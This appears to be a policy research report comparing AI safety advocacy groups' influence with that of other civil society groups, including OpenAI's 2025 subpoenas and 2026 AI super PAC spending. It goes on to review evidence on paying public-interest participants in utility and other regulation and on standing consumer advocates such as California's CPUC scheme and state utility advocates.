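Safety-focused groups are somewhat less well represented than other civil society groups in Europe's formal structures. There is too little evidence to tell whether this is true elsewhere, but the field is small and fairly new, so it would submit few consultation responses even if every group took part.

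### Hours and access to models

Specialisation partly makes up for having fewer staff. In the earlier comparison, EDRi's 25 staff had about 130 hours for each AI consultation and Meta had about 620. On the same assumptions, three people working only on AI policy would have about as many hours as EDRi, and a safety-focused group with ten policy staff would have 420, about two-thirds of Meta's.

This comparison somewhat overstates the safety-focused groups' capacity for consultations, because they also spend time on legislation, research and press work. It also compares one group with one company, while the industry has many companies and several trade associations. Still, a rights group would have to be several times larger to match a safety-focused group's hours on AI, because it must also cover subjects such as policing, privacy and online speech.

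Lack of access to evidence is a problem more specific to safety-focused groups. A union can ask its members how scheduling software treats them, and a consumer group can collect complaints about a chatbot. A group that worries about what the next model will be able to do needs information about a system that only its developer has used. Specialist testers such as METR and Apollo Research get early access to some models, but they need the developer's agreement and usually have to accept limits on what they publish. Most advocacy groups get no early access. They can cite published test results, but they can't check a company's claim that a proposed test is impractical.

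Safety-focused groups therefore seem to have at least as much capacity as other civil society groups in staff time, and less in first-hand evidence.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, OpenAI served one subpoena (a legal demand for documents or testimony) on Encode and another on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, personally (Krietzberg, 2025, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*). Encode was then working on SB 53, a California bill that required developers of the most capable models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

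The subpoenas were part of the litigation between Elon Musk and OpenAI, in which Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. OpenAI asked for documents about any role Musk had in founding Encode, and for any communications with Musk or Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin answered that no such documents existed, according to *OpenAI #15*, a commentary by thezvi that strongly criticizes the company. Calvin also said OpenAI had asked for private messages with California legislators.

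Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that the company was trying to intimidate anyone. According to The Decoder, he said that Encode had sided with Musk early on, and that OpenAI wanted to preserve evidence and find out about conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He said that serving papers through a sheriff's deputy was standard procedure. He also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only sent "comments for harmonization with other standards."

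The explanation is plausible for the questions about Musk, because Encode had taken a side in the case. It is a weaker explanation for the request for messages with legislators. OpenAI's motive is hard to establish from outside, but a subpoena takes up a small group's time whatever the motive. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, reports that a man brought legal papers to Tyler Johnston's home on 19 August. Johnston founded The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies and had published a 50-page report on OpenAI. He was its only employee, so responding to the subpoena took time away from the group's other work.

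OpenAI also subpoenaed organisations outside the safety field, including the San Francisco Foundation, a local charity, and Ekō, which campaigns against corporate abuses. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the subpoenas among several reasons why leaders of non-profits and foundations in general are uneasy about OpenAI's foundation. The episode is good evidence that legal pressure can disrupt small critics of a large company, but weaker evidence that safety-focused groups face more of it than others. The subpoenas did not stop SB 53, which became law in September 2025.

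### Fellowships, chairs and friendly developers

The same donors also fund people inside government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy helped to start, runs a fellowship that places technical experts in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks and pays many of their salaries. The fellows work for their host office and do not have to promote any donor's views, but a congressional office with a fellow who knows the research on severe risks is more likely to understand a submission about them. Fellows may also be in place before drafting begins, when officials are most open to alternatives.

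Fellowships of this kind also exist outside the safety field. TechCongress, which has a broader mission, has placed technologists in Congress since 2016. But few labour or civil rights groups have a donor willing to pay for a comparable programme in their own area of AI policy.

In Europe, some of the thirteen experts who wrote the code for general-purpose AI already shared these groups' concerns. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the working group on technical measures against systemic risk, had publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of the group on companies' internal governance, came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation that has received funding from Open Philanthropy. Other chairs had different priorities. Marietje Schaake, for example, is a former member of the European Parliament known mainly for criticising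 the power of technology companies.

Safety-focused groups also have allies among the developers, which is rare for groups that work on discrimination or workplace surveillance. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed and gave $20 million in early 2026 to Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards. This support can help a group get a hearing, since officials know at least one developer considers its request feasible. But it also gives opponents an easy argument. Citation Needed's *Public First*, a profile of the organisation's election network, notes that critics suspect Anthropic of promoting rules that would benefit its own business.

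### Election spending in 2026

Two networks of super PACs did most of the AI-related election spending in the 2026 midterms. A super PAC can spend unlimited amounts supporting or opposing candidates as long as it doesn't coordinate with their campaigns. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national framework that overrides state laws. The other, Public First, is tied to Public First Action and wants stronger safeguards.

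The figures for Leading the Future below come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which uses federal filings. The total for Public First is the sum of the spending in Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and *Defending Our Values PAC*, which cover the network's Democratic and Republican arms.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on races, to early December 2026 | $37.6 million | $26.4 million |
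| Number of races | 50 | 14 (by 22 October) |
| Largest disclosed sources | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $50 million together; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Public First Action, at least $23.3 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $8.2 million against | $15.0 million in support |
| Source | Citation Needed | Transformer, Citation Needed |

Leading the Future spent about 1.4 times as much as its rival, a far smaller gap than in lobbying budgets. The safety side was ahead for a while. In late June, Fortune (2026) put spending by "pro-safety" super PACs at nearly $28 million and by "pro-innovation" ones at $22 million, counting groups outside the two networks.

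Amounts raised are less certain than amounts spent. According to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, but the filings show $80.8 million. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports a similar announcement by the group on the other side. Both networks include a non-profit that doesn't have to disclose its donors, so some of the money missing from the filings may be there.

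Public First's funding is particularly opaque. Its two party-facing super PACs had raised $29.2 million by the end of September, about 80% of it from Public First Action. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million but barred its use in federal elections. If Public First Action kept to that condition, other donors supplied at least $23.3 million, and most of them are unknown. Anthropic's money could still have helped indirectly by covering the organisation's other costs. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticised this secrecy early in the campaign. The disclosed donors include Anthropic employees, who gave the network about $3.2 million, including $1 million from chief executive Dario Amodei.

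This money is therefore a poor guide to the resources of ordinary safety-focused groups. American charities such as FLI and the Center for AI Safety are not allowed to support or oppose candidates. There are some personal links, such as Brad Carson, who leads Public First's Democratic arm and is also president of ARI. But Molly White, who runs Citation Needed, said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the contest "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Groups without such backers spent much less. White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) reports that the Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as workers and activists, spent $612,000 on one North Carolina race.

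The spending also achieved little. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, more than two-fifths of it in New York's 12th District. Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, lost that primary even though more AI money was spent for him than against him. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the winner had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future didn't clearly gain from the result.

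Super PACs try to influence who gets elected to legislatures, but unelected officials, outside experts and standards committees run most consultations. Election spending can still affect consultations through Congress, whose members can press an agency to change a draft. Congress could also pass a law overriding state AI rules, which would cancel some state rulemakings before anyone could comment. Fear of a well-funded opponent might sway members even if the money rarely decides a race. Nobody has yet traced a change in an AI rule to this spending.

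### Whose concerns gained more ground

Rights and labour groups complain that governments have paid too much attention to severe risks and too little to harms people already experience. Before the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress and Amnesty International, made this case in an open letter to the prime minister. They objected that the summit left out workers and communities affected by AI, and that its focus on remote risks from the most advanced models suited the companies building them.

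The EU's code for general-purpose AI gives the complaint some support. Concerns about severe risks remained in every draft, but the list of risks that companies must always assess does not include large-scale discrimination, which rights groups wanted added.

Safety-focused groups may deserve only part of the credit. Several large developers already tested for biological and cyber risks under their own policies, so a legal duty to do so added relatively little to their burden. Governments also have national security reasons to care about both risks. The AI Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, a definition that covers cyberattacks more easily than biased hiring. Safety-focused groups got much of what they wanted, which lobbying research calls high preference attainment, but it is uncertain how much their own influence contributed.

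The wider AI Act is more favourable to rights groups because it bans some uses of AI and regulates its use in hiring, credit and policing, which are closer to their concerns. However, the EU has postponed the duties on high-risk systems, while the duties on general-purpose models, which safety-focused groups care about most, have applied since August 2025.

Safety-focused groups and other civil society groups have both done badly in Washington since 2025. The Brennan Center (2025) argues that much of the AI Action Plan echoes industry lobbyists and sidesteps AI safety and environmental harms. This slightly overstates the neglect of safety, because the plan calls for testing advanced models for national security risks and for research into how they work. The plan offers rights groups less and does not propose a federal privacy law. But its safety measures suited a government interested in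 security and competition with China, so they are weak evidence that safety-focused groups persuaded officials.

Safety-focused groups therefore probably have no less influence than other civil society groups, and they may have more where a rule concerns the most capable models. The two also sometimes cooperate. In April 2026, The Tech Oversight Project (2026) announced that AI safety groups had joined parents', children's safety, environmental and watchdog organisations in asking politicians to disavow support from AI super PACs. All of them could lose state-level protections if Congress overrides state AI laws.

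## Does paying public-interest participants work?

Paying public-interest groups brings them into regulatory cases they could not otherwise afford, and it has probably changed some expensive decisions. The savings are much less certain, because nearly every estimate comes from the groups that receive the money or the bodies that award it. Most of the evidence is about electricity, gas and telephone regulation, where several regulators have tried paying public-interest participants' costs in a proceeding, which is called intervenor compensation.

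### How California pays

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates the state's private electricity, gas, water and telephone companies and sets many of their prices. Its cases resemble trials, with testimony and cross-examination, so a group without a lawyer or an expert witness is at a serious disadvantage. The CPUC began paying participants in 1981. The California State Auditor's *California Public Utilities Commission* (2013), the most thorough independent review of the scheme, describes a process that works roughly like this:

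1. The participant shows that it is a customer of the utility or represents customers. Most claimants are organisations whose bylaws authorise them to speak for households or small businesses.
2. It shows "significant financial hardship". An individual must prove that they can't afford to take part. A group only has to show that each member's stake is small compared with the cost. In 2010, for example, one group passed by comparing an average household bill with the $150,000 it expected to spend.
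3. It files a notice of intent, usually within 30 days of the first procedural meeting, with its planned work and estimated costs. A judge may then rule on hardship, but under Public.Law's *Public Utilities Code section 1804* a favourable ruling "in no way ensures compensation".
4. It takes part in the case at its own expense.
5. Within 60 days of the final decision, it claims its costs, with time sheets and receipts.
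6. A judge checks whether it made a "substantial contribution" to the decision, which hours were reasonable, and whether its hourly rates match what people with similar experience earn.
7. The CPUC votes on the award, which the law says it should do within 75 days of the claim.
8. The utility pays the award and recovers the money from its customers through higher rates. If the case concerned a whole industry, the CPUC pays from fees that customers have already paid.

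The hardship test for groups essentially puts Olson's argument into law. The CPUC awarded $25.5 million from 2008 through 2012, or about 13 cents a year per Californian. Utilities can add the cost of these awards to their customers' bills.

Some customers object to helping pay for groups they disagree with, which is fair, but they already help pay for the utilities' side. Westbrook, Ung-Kono and colleagues (2026) point out in *Powering Participation*, a report by two organisations that support such schemes, that utilities can recover their own legal and expert costs through customers' rates. In the early 1980s, California considered a voluntary alternative in which utilities would enclose advocates' fundraising appeals with their bills. The US Supreme Court ruled against such inserts in 1986 because they could infringe the utilities' freedom of speech.

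### What counts as a substantial contribution

A group normally meets the test if the CPUC adopts at least part of one of its factual claims, legal arguments or recommendations. It can also qualify by adding something useful to another party's case. When it reviewed the scheme in the late 1990s, the CPUC decided against paying everyone who took part in good faith, because that would have made the test "meaningless" as a control.

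Basing payment on what the regulator adopted could reward groups for telling it what it already wanted to hear. The CPUC reduces this risk by sometimes paying for arguments it rejected. State auditors found one case in which it rejected a group's position on two issues but decided the group had still improved its deliberations. Stricter tests can leave a scheme unused. Colorado has had a compensation law since 1996, but regulators told Westbrook and colleagues that its criteria are so demanding that no group has ever received money.

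The courts have limited what the CPUC can pay. After AT&T withdrew its bid to buy T-Mobile in 2011, the CPUC closed its review without ruling on the deal, but still paid the consumer groups that had taken part. A state appeal court held in 2016 that the groups could be paid for contributing to orders made during the review. Two years later, according to Justia's summary of *New Cingular Wireless PCS, LLC v. Public Utilities Commission*, the court added that helping with an interim order did not by itself justify "awarding every penny" of a claim. A company can therefore reduce its opponents' payment by withdrawing, even if it withdrew partly because of their opposition.

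### One claim from start to finish

Small Business Utility Advocates joined a CPUC rulemaking on whether Californians could afford their utility bills. It filed its notice of intent in October 2021. It mainly asked the CPUC to measure affordability for small businesses separately from households. In December 2025 the CPUC decided this was not feasible.

SBUA claimed its costs anyway, on the day of the deadline. It pointed out that utilities' cost reports now included sample bills for small businesses, and that the CPUC had revised its draft to acknowledge that small businesses' problems deserved attention. The CPUC's *Decision Granting Compensation to Small Business Utility Advocates for Substantial Contribution* (2026) accepted this as a substantial contribution but awarded less than SBUA had claimed.

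| | Claimed | Awarded |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of advocacy | 106.65 | 91.45 |
| Payment for advocacy | $73,446.75 | $61,843.25 |
| Hours of claim preparation, at half rate | 13.15 | 9.15 |
| Payment for claim preparation | $5,066.88 | $3,496.88 |
| Total | $78,513.63 | $65,340.13 |

The CPUC approved every hourly rate, from $460 for an analyst to $830 for SBUA's general counsel, so the whole 17% reduction came from disallowed hours. The largest cut reduced the general counsel's 2025 hours from 13.5 to 8.6. SBUA received its award in August 2026, almost five years after it began the work.

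About 40% of the advocacy hours SBUA claimed were for meetings, including private ones with commissioners and their staff. The CPUC requested two of the meetings. The scheme can therefore pay for the kind of access that civil society groups have lacked in Brussels, as well as for written submissions.

Some claims fare much worse. The Green Power Institute requested $212,935 for its comments on utilities' wildfire plans, and the CPUC's *Decision Granting Compensation to Green Power Institute for Substantial Contribution* (2026) awarded $105,599.80. About $67,800 of the cut came from disallowed hours, valued at the rates the group requested. Lower hourly rates accounted for another $16,100, and a further adjustment for $23,400. The group also said it spent 10% of its time on one issue, but its time sheets showed about 4%.

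### Padded claims

Legislators ordered the state audit because of complaints that groups were abusing the scheme and receiving too much, according to Broder's *Auditor gives high marks to PUC consumer support program*. The auditors found no widespread abuse. The CPUC had reduced 80% of claims, by $4.9 million in total. In the 20 awards the auditors examined closely, it had cut 13% of the money requested, mostly because of high hourly rates and excessive hours.

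The auditors thought this kind of review worked better than inspecting a group's accounts, because someone who inflates their hours can inflate their time sheets too. A judge who followed the case can tell that a five-page filing contains only one page of analysis and cut the hours to match.

CPUC staff could not show that they routinely verified qualifications. The former director of one large recipient, the Utility Consumers' Action Network (UCAN), had claimed compensation as a lawyer although his licence had been inactive for more than 23 years. Staff also had no procedure for detecting a conflict of interest that the law prohibits, and the CPUC overpaid about $40,000 in interest on late awards because of arithmetic mistakes.

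Heavy cutting can also encourage inflated claims. One participant told Westbrook and colleagues that seemingly arbitrary reductions to carefully recorded hours made them "feel tempted to inflate" future claims. If enough groups inflate their claims, judges will have good reason to cut even more.

### Repeat recipients and late payment

Ten groups received 84% of the money from 2008 through 2012, and half of it went to one of them, The Utility Reform Network (TURN). The table uses the State Auditor's figures. The last column shows how much each group depended on the scheme in a single recent year.

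| Recipient | Awarded, 2008–2012 | Share of all awards | Share of the group's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Utility Reform Network | $12.7 million | 50% | 89% |
| Utility Consumers' Action Network | $3.0 million | 12% | 24% |
| Disability Rights Advocates | $1.3 million | 5% | 2% |
| Aglet Consumer Alliance | $0.9 million | 4% | 100% |
| The next six groups | $3.4 million | 14% | under 1% to 100% |
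| All others | $4.1 million | 16% | not calculated |

The ten groups' combined awards were between $3.1 million and $3.6 million in every year except 2009, when they reached $7.8 million because several large cases had ended. TURN received $24.8 million between 2020 and early 2024, almost twice its awards in the previous five years, according to an Orange County Register article summarised on TURN's website.

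Payments under California's separate scheme for insurance cases are even more concentrated. Consumer Watchdog received $1.43 million in 2025, or 97% of the total (Araullo, *Consumer Watchdog received 97% of California intervenor fees in 2025, data shows*).

Some concentration probably makes these schemes effective. Carpenter and colleagues' study of financial rules linked success to technical expertise, and a group that handles dozens of utility cases a year will acquire more of it than one that appears once. One of Westbrook and colleagues' interviewees liked having a range of participants but said that newcomers who don't know the process "slow everything down". But the regulars may miss some people's concerns. Another interviewee said that very poor customers who are about to lose their service often have nobody to speak for them, even when compensation is available.

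Late payment makes the concentration worse. From 2008 through 2012, the CPUC decided only 6% of claims within the 75 days allowed by law, and 30% were more than six months late. It took 174 days to decide SBUA's claim in 2026 and 972 to decide the Green Power Institute's. The CPUC's March list of pending *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2026) still included a claim for $596,586.50 filed in December 2024. In the California State Auditor's *Report 2012-118 All Recommendation Responses*, the CPUC blamed the delays on staff shortages.

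A group that often takes part told Westbrook and colleagues that it waits an average of about 30 months from the start of a case to payment. Some groups borrow at 9% or 10% while they wait. The CPUC pays interest on overdue awards, but at a much lower rate, so a group that borrows can lose money even if it wins its full claim. An established group can support itself with awards from earlier cases, which a new group doesn't have.

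Groups also risk learning too late that they don't qualify. In one of the 20 awards the auditors examined, the CPUC did not rule on eligibility until the case was over, then rejected a claim for more than $45,000. The Clean Coalition's *Application for Rehearing of D.18-11-010* (2018) made a similar complaint and warned that a permanent finding of ineligibility could be a "death sentence" for a public-interest organisation.

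Michigan avoids much of this by awarding grants at the start. Groups receive up to 85% of the grant as they incur costs, and the rest once an independent board has approved their final report. But earlier payment doesn't guarantee wider participation. Nobody applied to Maine's scheme while it paid at the end of a case. In 2024 it began offering money earlier, and by May 2026 only one group had asked for any.

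### Changed decisions and claimed savings

The best evidence that paid groups change decisions comes from individual cases. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a large utility, asked the CPUC to raise its 2025 and 2026 spending limits for connecting new customers by more than $3 billion. TURN argued that the forecast included projects PG&E could not finish in time, and proposed a cutoff date. The CPUC adopted the date, which removed 4,660 projects and $510 million from the 2026 limit. It also used the lower growth rate TURN recommended.

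The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Granting Compensation to The Utility Reform Network for Substantial Contribution* (2026) awarded TURN the full $289,380 it had claimed. The commission marked TURN's account of these changes "verified". TURN also said it had helped to cut the limits by more than $1.7 billion, but the commission marked that section only as "noted".

TURN itself wrote that the benefit to customers was hard to estimate, because PG&E might not have spent up to the limits anyway. The state's permanent ratepayer advocate had also asked for lower limits, using a different analysis, so the CPUC might have cut the limits even without TURN. TURN's expert was a former CPUC judge who charged $750 an hour, which suggests that compensation lets consumer groups hire the kind of insider that companies can already afford.

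The State Auditor's report also cites savings of $354 million in a case for which TURN received $784,000, and $130 million in one for which UCAN received $586,000. The auditors took both savings figures from the CPUC's own decisions rather than estimating them independently. Their own findings concern participation. They found that participants included groups representing disabled people, farmers, low-income customers and the residents near a single road, and one community group told them that it could not have taken part without the scheme.

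The awards could be worth their cost even if the claimed savings are badly exaggerated. If TURN was responsible for just 7.2% of the $354 million, that one case would have covered everything the CPUC awarded to all groups in five years. But the auditors picked out unusually large successes, so this doesn't prove that the typical award pays for itself. Lower bills are also a loss to the utility's shareholders and can mean slower repairs or connections, so the savings overstate the gain to society.

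Michigan's board publishes estimated savings for each grant, but it credits two grantees with the same $124 million saving in one electricity case and the same $19.6 million saving in another. Westbrook and colleagues reproduce the board's figures, which add up to about $598 million for grants that closed in 2024. Counting each repeated saving once reduces the total to about $454 million. The board also has an interest in showing that its grants worked, and the state attorney general receives separate funding to represent customers in such cases.

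Estimates like these are possible because utility cases are often about a price. Rules on safety or discrimination, including most AI rules, rarely involve a comparable figure.

### Why the FTC's scheme ended

The Magnuson-Moss Act of 1975 strengthened the Federal Trade Commission's power to make rules against unfair business practices through hearings with some cross-examination. It also let the FTC pay the costs of participants who could not afford to take part and whose interest would otherwise have gone unrepresented. The FTC could spend up to $1 million a year, with no more than a quarter going to parties the rules would regulate.

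Most of the money went to consumer advocates. *Kept Critics* (1981), a hostile article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, puts the total at nearly $2 million. It cites testimony to Congress that supporters of more regulation received 95% of the payments between November 1978 and May 1979.

That percentage is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because most companies could pay their own lawyers and the law deliberately limited their share. But the FTC was in a more awkward position than the CPUC, which usually judges a utility's request. The FTC had proposed the rules itself and was choosing which outsiders to pay to comment on them. A group hoping for another grant had a reason to go easy on the agency, which is what the phrase "kept critics" meant. This is the best argument for having an independent board choose whom to fund, as Michigan does.

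In *Funding Public Participation in Agency Proceedings*, law professor Barry Boyer examined four years of the FTC's scheme and the charge that it was an expensive, one-sided subsidy. He concluded that much of the criticism stemmed from the agency's limited resources. His conclusion supports running such a scheme with more staff, but it doesn't resolve the objection to an agency paying supporters of its own proposals.

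By then the FTC had angered several industries with proposals on children's advertising, used cars and funerals, and businesses saw the payments as public money for their opponents. In 1980 Congress lowered the yearly limit to $750,000 and capped what any one participant could receive. The payments then dwindled, and Congress repealed the FTC's power to make them in 1994. California's scheme has survived similar hostility for much longer, perhaps partly because customers fund it through their bills and it doesn't need a new appropriation each year.

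### Why other federal agencies rarely pay

Other agencies that funded participants in the 1970s included those responsible for food and drugs and for road safety, according to testimony published by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC, 2021). Congress never adopted a general policy on such funding, and the movement soon faded.

Without a statute that specifically allows them to pay participants, most agencies lack clear legal authority to do so. A federal agency can spend money only on purposes that Congress has approved. The government's chief auditor accepted in the 1970s that an agency could sometimes treat paying participants as a necessary expense of its work. But a federal appeals court held in *Greene County Planning Board v. Federal Power Commission* that the commission, FERC's predecessor, needed permission from Congress. An agency that pays participants from its general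 budget therefore risks a lawsuit.

In 1978 Congress told FERC to create an Office of Public Participation and allowed it to pay participants in significant cases. To qualify for payment, participants had to face financial hardship and have contributed substantially to the approval of a position they advocated, a narrower test than California's. FERC took no step to set up the office until February 2021, according to Altschuler, Hill and Van Horn.

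FERC has now set up the office but has not used its power to pay participants. FERC's *A Letter from the Directors* (2026) describes the office's work as outreach, education and help with procedure. The office can teach people how to intervene in a pipeline case, but they still have to find the money for an engineer.

RTO Insider's *Citizens Groups Seek Public Funding for FERC Interventions* reports that citizens' groups have argued that the 1978 law requires FERC to fund them. The argument looks weak, because the law says that FERC "may" provide compensation. The Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act for 1993 and its successors fund FERC, and the 1993 act bars using that money to pay outside parties who intervene in proceedings. Congress would probably have to change this ban before FERC could run a scheme like California's.

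FERC's experience fits a pattern that Jacobs (2024) finds in the history of energy regulation, where modest efforts to widen participation can succeed but more ambitious ones generally falter. Jacobs attributes this to conflicts between public involvement and other aims, such as expertise and effective administration. California is a partial exception, though its scheme mostly pays specialists who can work within the existing procedure.

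### Canada's two schemes

The Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC) regulates both telecommunications and broadcasting, but it has funded participants in the two sectors differently.

In telecommunications, the CRTC can order companies to pay a participant's costs after a proceeding. It considers whether the participant represented subscribers with an interest in the outcome, took part responsibly, and helped the CRTC understand the issues better. The companies usually share the bill according to their revenues, and a published scale sets the hourly or daily rates. A group can qualify even if the CRTC rejects all of its requests, so it has less reason to agree with the regulator than it would under a test based on success. But the CRTC still judges how useful its critics were, and groups still have to wait for their money.

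The CRTC had no equivalent power in broadcasting. When it approved the telecommunications company BCE's purchase of the broadcaster CTV in 2011, it had BCE contribute $3 million towards a Broadcasting Participation Fund. The fund is independent and decides claims itself, so a group that criticises the CRTC doesn't depend on it for payment.

That independence came with an unreliable income. The broadcasting fund relied largely on one-off contributions from company mergers, which are unrelated to the number of hearings the CRTC holds. In telecommunications, the companies in each case pay participants' costs, so funding grows with the number of cases. A 2023 change to the Broadcasting Act lets the CRTC require broadcasters and streaming services to support public-interest participation, which could give the broadcasting fund a steadier income.

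## Do standing advocates, reserved seats and balance rules work?

Standing advocates have changed some regulatory decisions, mainly on electricity prices, but politicians can cut their funding or abolish them. Reserved seats and balance rules have changed who attends, but there is much less evidence that they change what a committee or regulator decides.

### What utility consumer advocates do

A standing advocate is a permanent, funded office or body that represents consumers or the public before a regulator. Unlike a group paid per proceeding, it has income between cases, so it doesn't have to win one to afford the next. Most US states created one for utility customers, mainly in the 1970s and 1980s, when fuel costs were pushing up electricity bills. *Public Utilities Commissions and Consumer Advocates*, a National Council on Electricity Policy guide for state officials, explains that individual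 customers could not realistically take part in the regulators' complex legal proceedings.

The advocate works mainly on rate reviews, in which a state regulator decides what a utility may charge, including which costs it can recover from customers and what return its shareholders can earn on their investment. The advocate receives everything the utility files, presents its own evidence and witnesses, and can appeal to the courts. It has no vote, but a regulator that rejects its evidence without giving reasons risks losing the appeal.

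*The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013) describes how the Illinois utility Commonwealth Edison asked for a return of 11.0% in 2006. The Citizens Utility Board, a non-profit advocate, hired an expert who used a different valuation method to argue for much less. The regulator allowed 10.045%, slightly below the 10.19% its own staff had recommended.

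### The effect on returns and bills

Fremeth and colleagues also ran the best statistical test of these offices, comparing outcomes with and without an advocate across all 1,349 major electricity rate reviews between 1980 and 2007. They controlled for permanent differences between states and for factors such as interest rates, fuel costs and party politics. They also corrected for utilities' tendency to ask for a review when they expect a good result.

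Regulators allowed utilities returns about 0.45 percentage points lower where an advocate existed. The average utility in the sample had $1.75 billion of shareholders' money invested in 2007, so the difference was worth about $7.9 million a year. The average advocate's office cost $1 million to $2 million in 2009. If the estimate is right, an office could save one utility's customers several times what it costs to run, although those savings come from shareholders and are not a gain to society as a whole.

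Each household saved only about $6 a year this way. The larger effect was on how customers shared the costs. Households in states with an advocate paid about $42 a year less, mostly because shops and factories paid more. The $42 estimate is shaky because it depends on just three states that created an advocate between 1990 and 2007.

States that create advocates may also be tougher on utilities in other ways. Holburn and Vanden Bergh (2006) found that Democrats with a precarious hold on power were especially likely to set up these offices. To separate the effect of advocates from other differences between states, Fremeth and colleagues used the presence of a state ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, to predict which states would have a utility advocate. The estimated effect rose to 0.83 points. However, they chose ombudsmen partly as a sign of pro-consumer feeling in a state,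 which weakens this check because that feeling could lead regulators to allow lower returns even without an advocate.

Utilities facing an advocate were also about 14 percentage points less likely to go through a review in a given year, when the average likelihood was 28%. Fremeth and colleagues think utilities held back requests they expected the advocate to fight. This helps customers while costs are rising, as in the early 1980s. But when costs fall, customers need a review to bring prices down, and advocates rarely manage to force one.

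Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025) found in *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* that utilities wait longer between reviews when their existing return suits them. They estimate that over the past three decades allowed returns have exceeded what investors would need by one to five percentage points, costing customers about $7 billion a year. Most states had an advocate for much of that time, so advocates have at best reduced the excess.

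### When the advocate is left out of the deal

Many rate cases end in a settlement, and who negotiates it matters a great deal. *Stipulations, the consumer advocate and utility regulation in Florida* (Littlechild, 2006) examined cases from 1976 to 2002. Florida's consumer advocate, the Office of Public Counsel, settled over 30% of the reviews of whether a utility was earning too much, and those settlements produced more than three-quarters of the price cuts from such reviews. The office may have picked the cases where large cuts were most likely, but it clearly played a central role in the bargaining.

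In August 2025 Florida Power & Light, which had requested a $2.5 billion rate increase, settled with a group of businesses and other organisations. The public counsel, Walt Trierweiler, called them "a minority coalition of very large customers" looking after their own interests (Ritchie, 2025, *Watchdog says Florida utility settlement benefits special interests*). His office and several consumer groups then filed a rival settlement. According to WUWF's *'Counter proposal' nixed in FPL rate case* (2025), the chairman of the state's regulator dismissed it without considering its terms. The regulator approved the company's settlement in November. The public counsel had full legal rights throughout the case, but the company had reached its settlement with other customers.

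### Who controls the advocate's budget

These offices are small for the work they do. Maryland's has about 30 people and $8 million a year, and Ohio's has about 35 people and $6.7 million, according to *Data center boom raises stakes for consumer advocates* (Tomich, 2025). Wisconsin has no state office and relies on a non-profit with six employees. Maryland's advocate plans to spend 40% of its 2027 budget on outside experts, a Maryland General Assembly budget analysis shows. Advocates told Katz and Schneider (2023) that, besides rate cases, they now have to attend working groups, task forces and legislative hearings.

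Their opponents, the utilities, don't have the same worry about money because they can pass their legal costs on to customers. Regulators have allowed this for at least a century (Bolgiano, 2025).

Many advocates get their money from a levy instead of general taxes. Ohio's office receives 3 cents from every $100 that customers pay in utility bills. Kansas charges the utilities whose cases its advocate can join. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Citizens' Utility Ratepayer Board Appropriations Report* (2025) puts the office's approved budget at $1.35 million. A levy keeps the cost off the state's budget, but legislators still decide how much the office can spend. In 2011 Ohio's governor and lawmakers cut their advocate's funding by almost half, and the head of the office resigned in protest. The budget is still below its 2011 level.

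Georgia went further and abolished its advocate, although Fremeth and colleagues knew of no state that had done so. It stopped funding the office in 2008 and repealed the law establishing it two years later. Inside Climate News' *Georgia Hasn't Had a Consumer Advocate for Electric Ratepayers for 18 Years* reports that a bill to restore the office failed again in March 2026. Opponents of the bill argue that the regulator already has employees to represent households and small businesses. But those employees work for the commissioners, and Robert Baker, a former commissioner, thinks they could lose their jobs for being uncooperative.

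Georgia's household electricity prices rose by about 50% between 2010 and 2024, while industrial prices rose by 15%. This is consistent with Fremeth and colleagues' results, but it is weak evidence by itself. Georgia was also paying for a nuclear plant that ran more than $20 billion over budget, and nobody has carefully compared Georgia with similar states that kept their advocates.

Public funding therefore made these offices vulnerable, but there is little sign that it discouraged them from speaking out. Tomich reports that some advocates faced political retaliation for criticising utilities too much.

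### Two advocates in finance

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat customers, must by law maintain a Financial Services Consumer Panel, consider what it says and publish responses from time to time. It must also maintain several panels for the industry. The FCA appoints the consumer panel's members and pays for it from fees on firms, while the Treasury has to approve the choice of chair.

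The panel's main advantage is that FCA staff discuss plans with it before publishing them, when proposals are still fairly easy to change. But the panel can only advise, and its members work part-time. Outsiders also see little of these early discussions, so they may never hear about it if the panel talks the FCA out of a bad idea.

The panel's best-known campaign, which lasted years, was for a legal duty of care towards customers. In 2021 Parliament required the FCA to consult on one, and in 2022 the FCA adopted the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. This is a real change in the rules and close to what the panel had asked for. However, consumer charities and members of Parliament had also pressed for it, and the FCA decided against giving customers a new right to sue firms that breach the duty. It also counts against the panel that banks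 went on mis-selling payment protection insurance for years after the panel was set up in 1998. Nobody seems to have tested the panel's influence as Fremeth and colleagues tested that of utility advocates.

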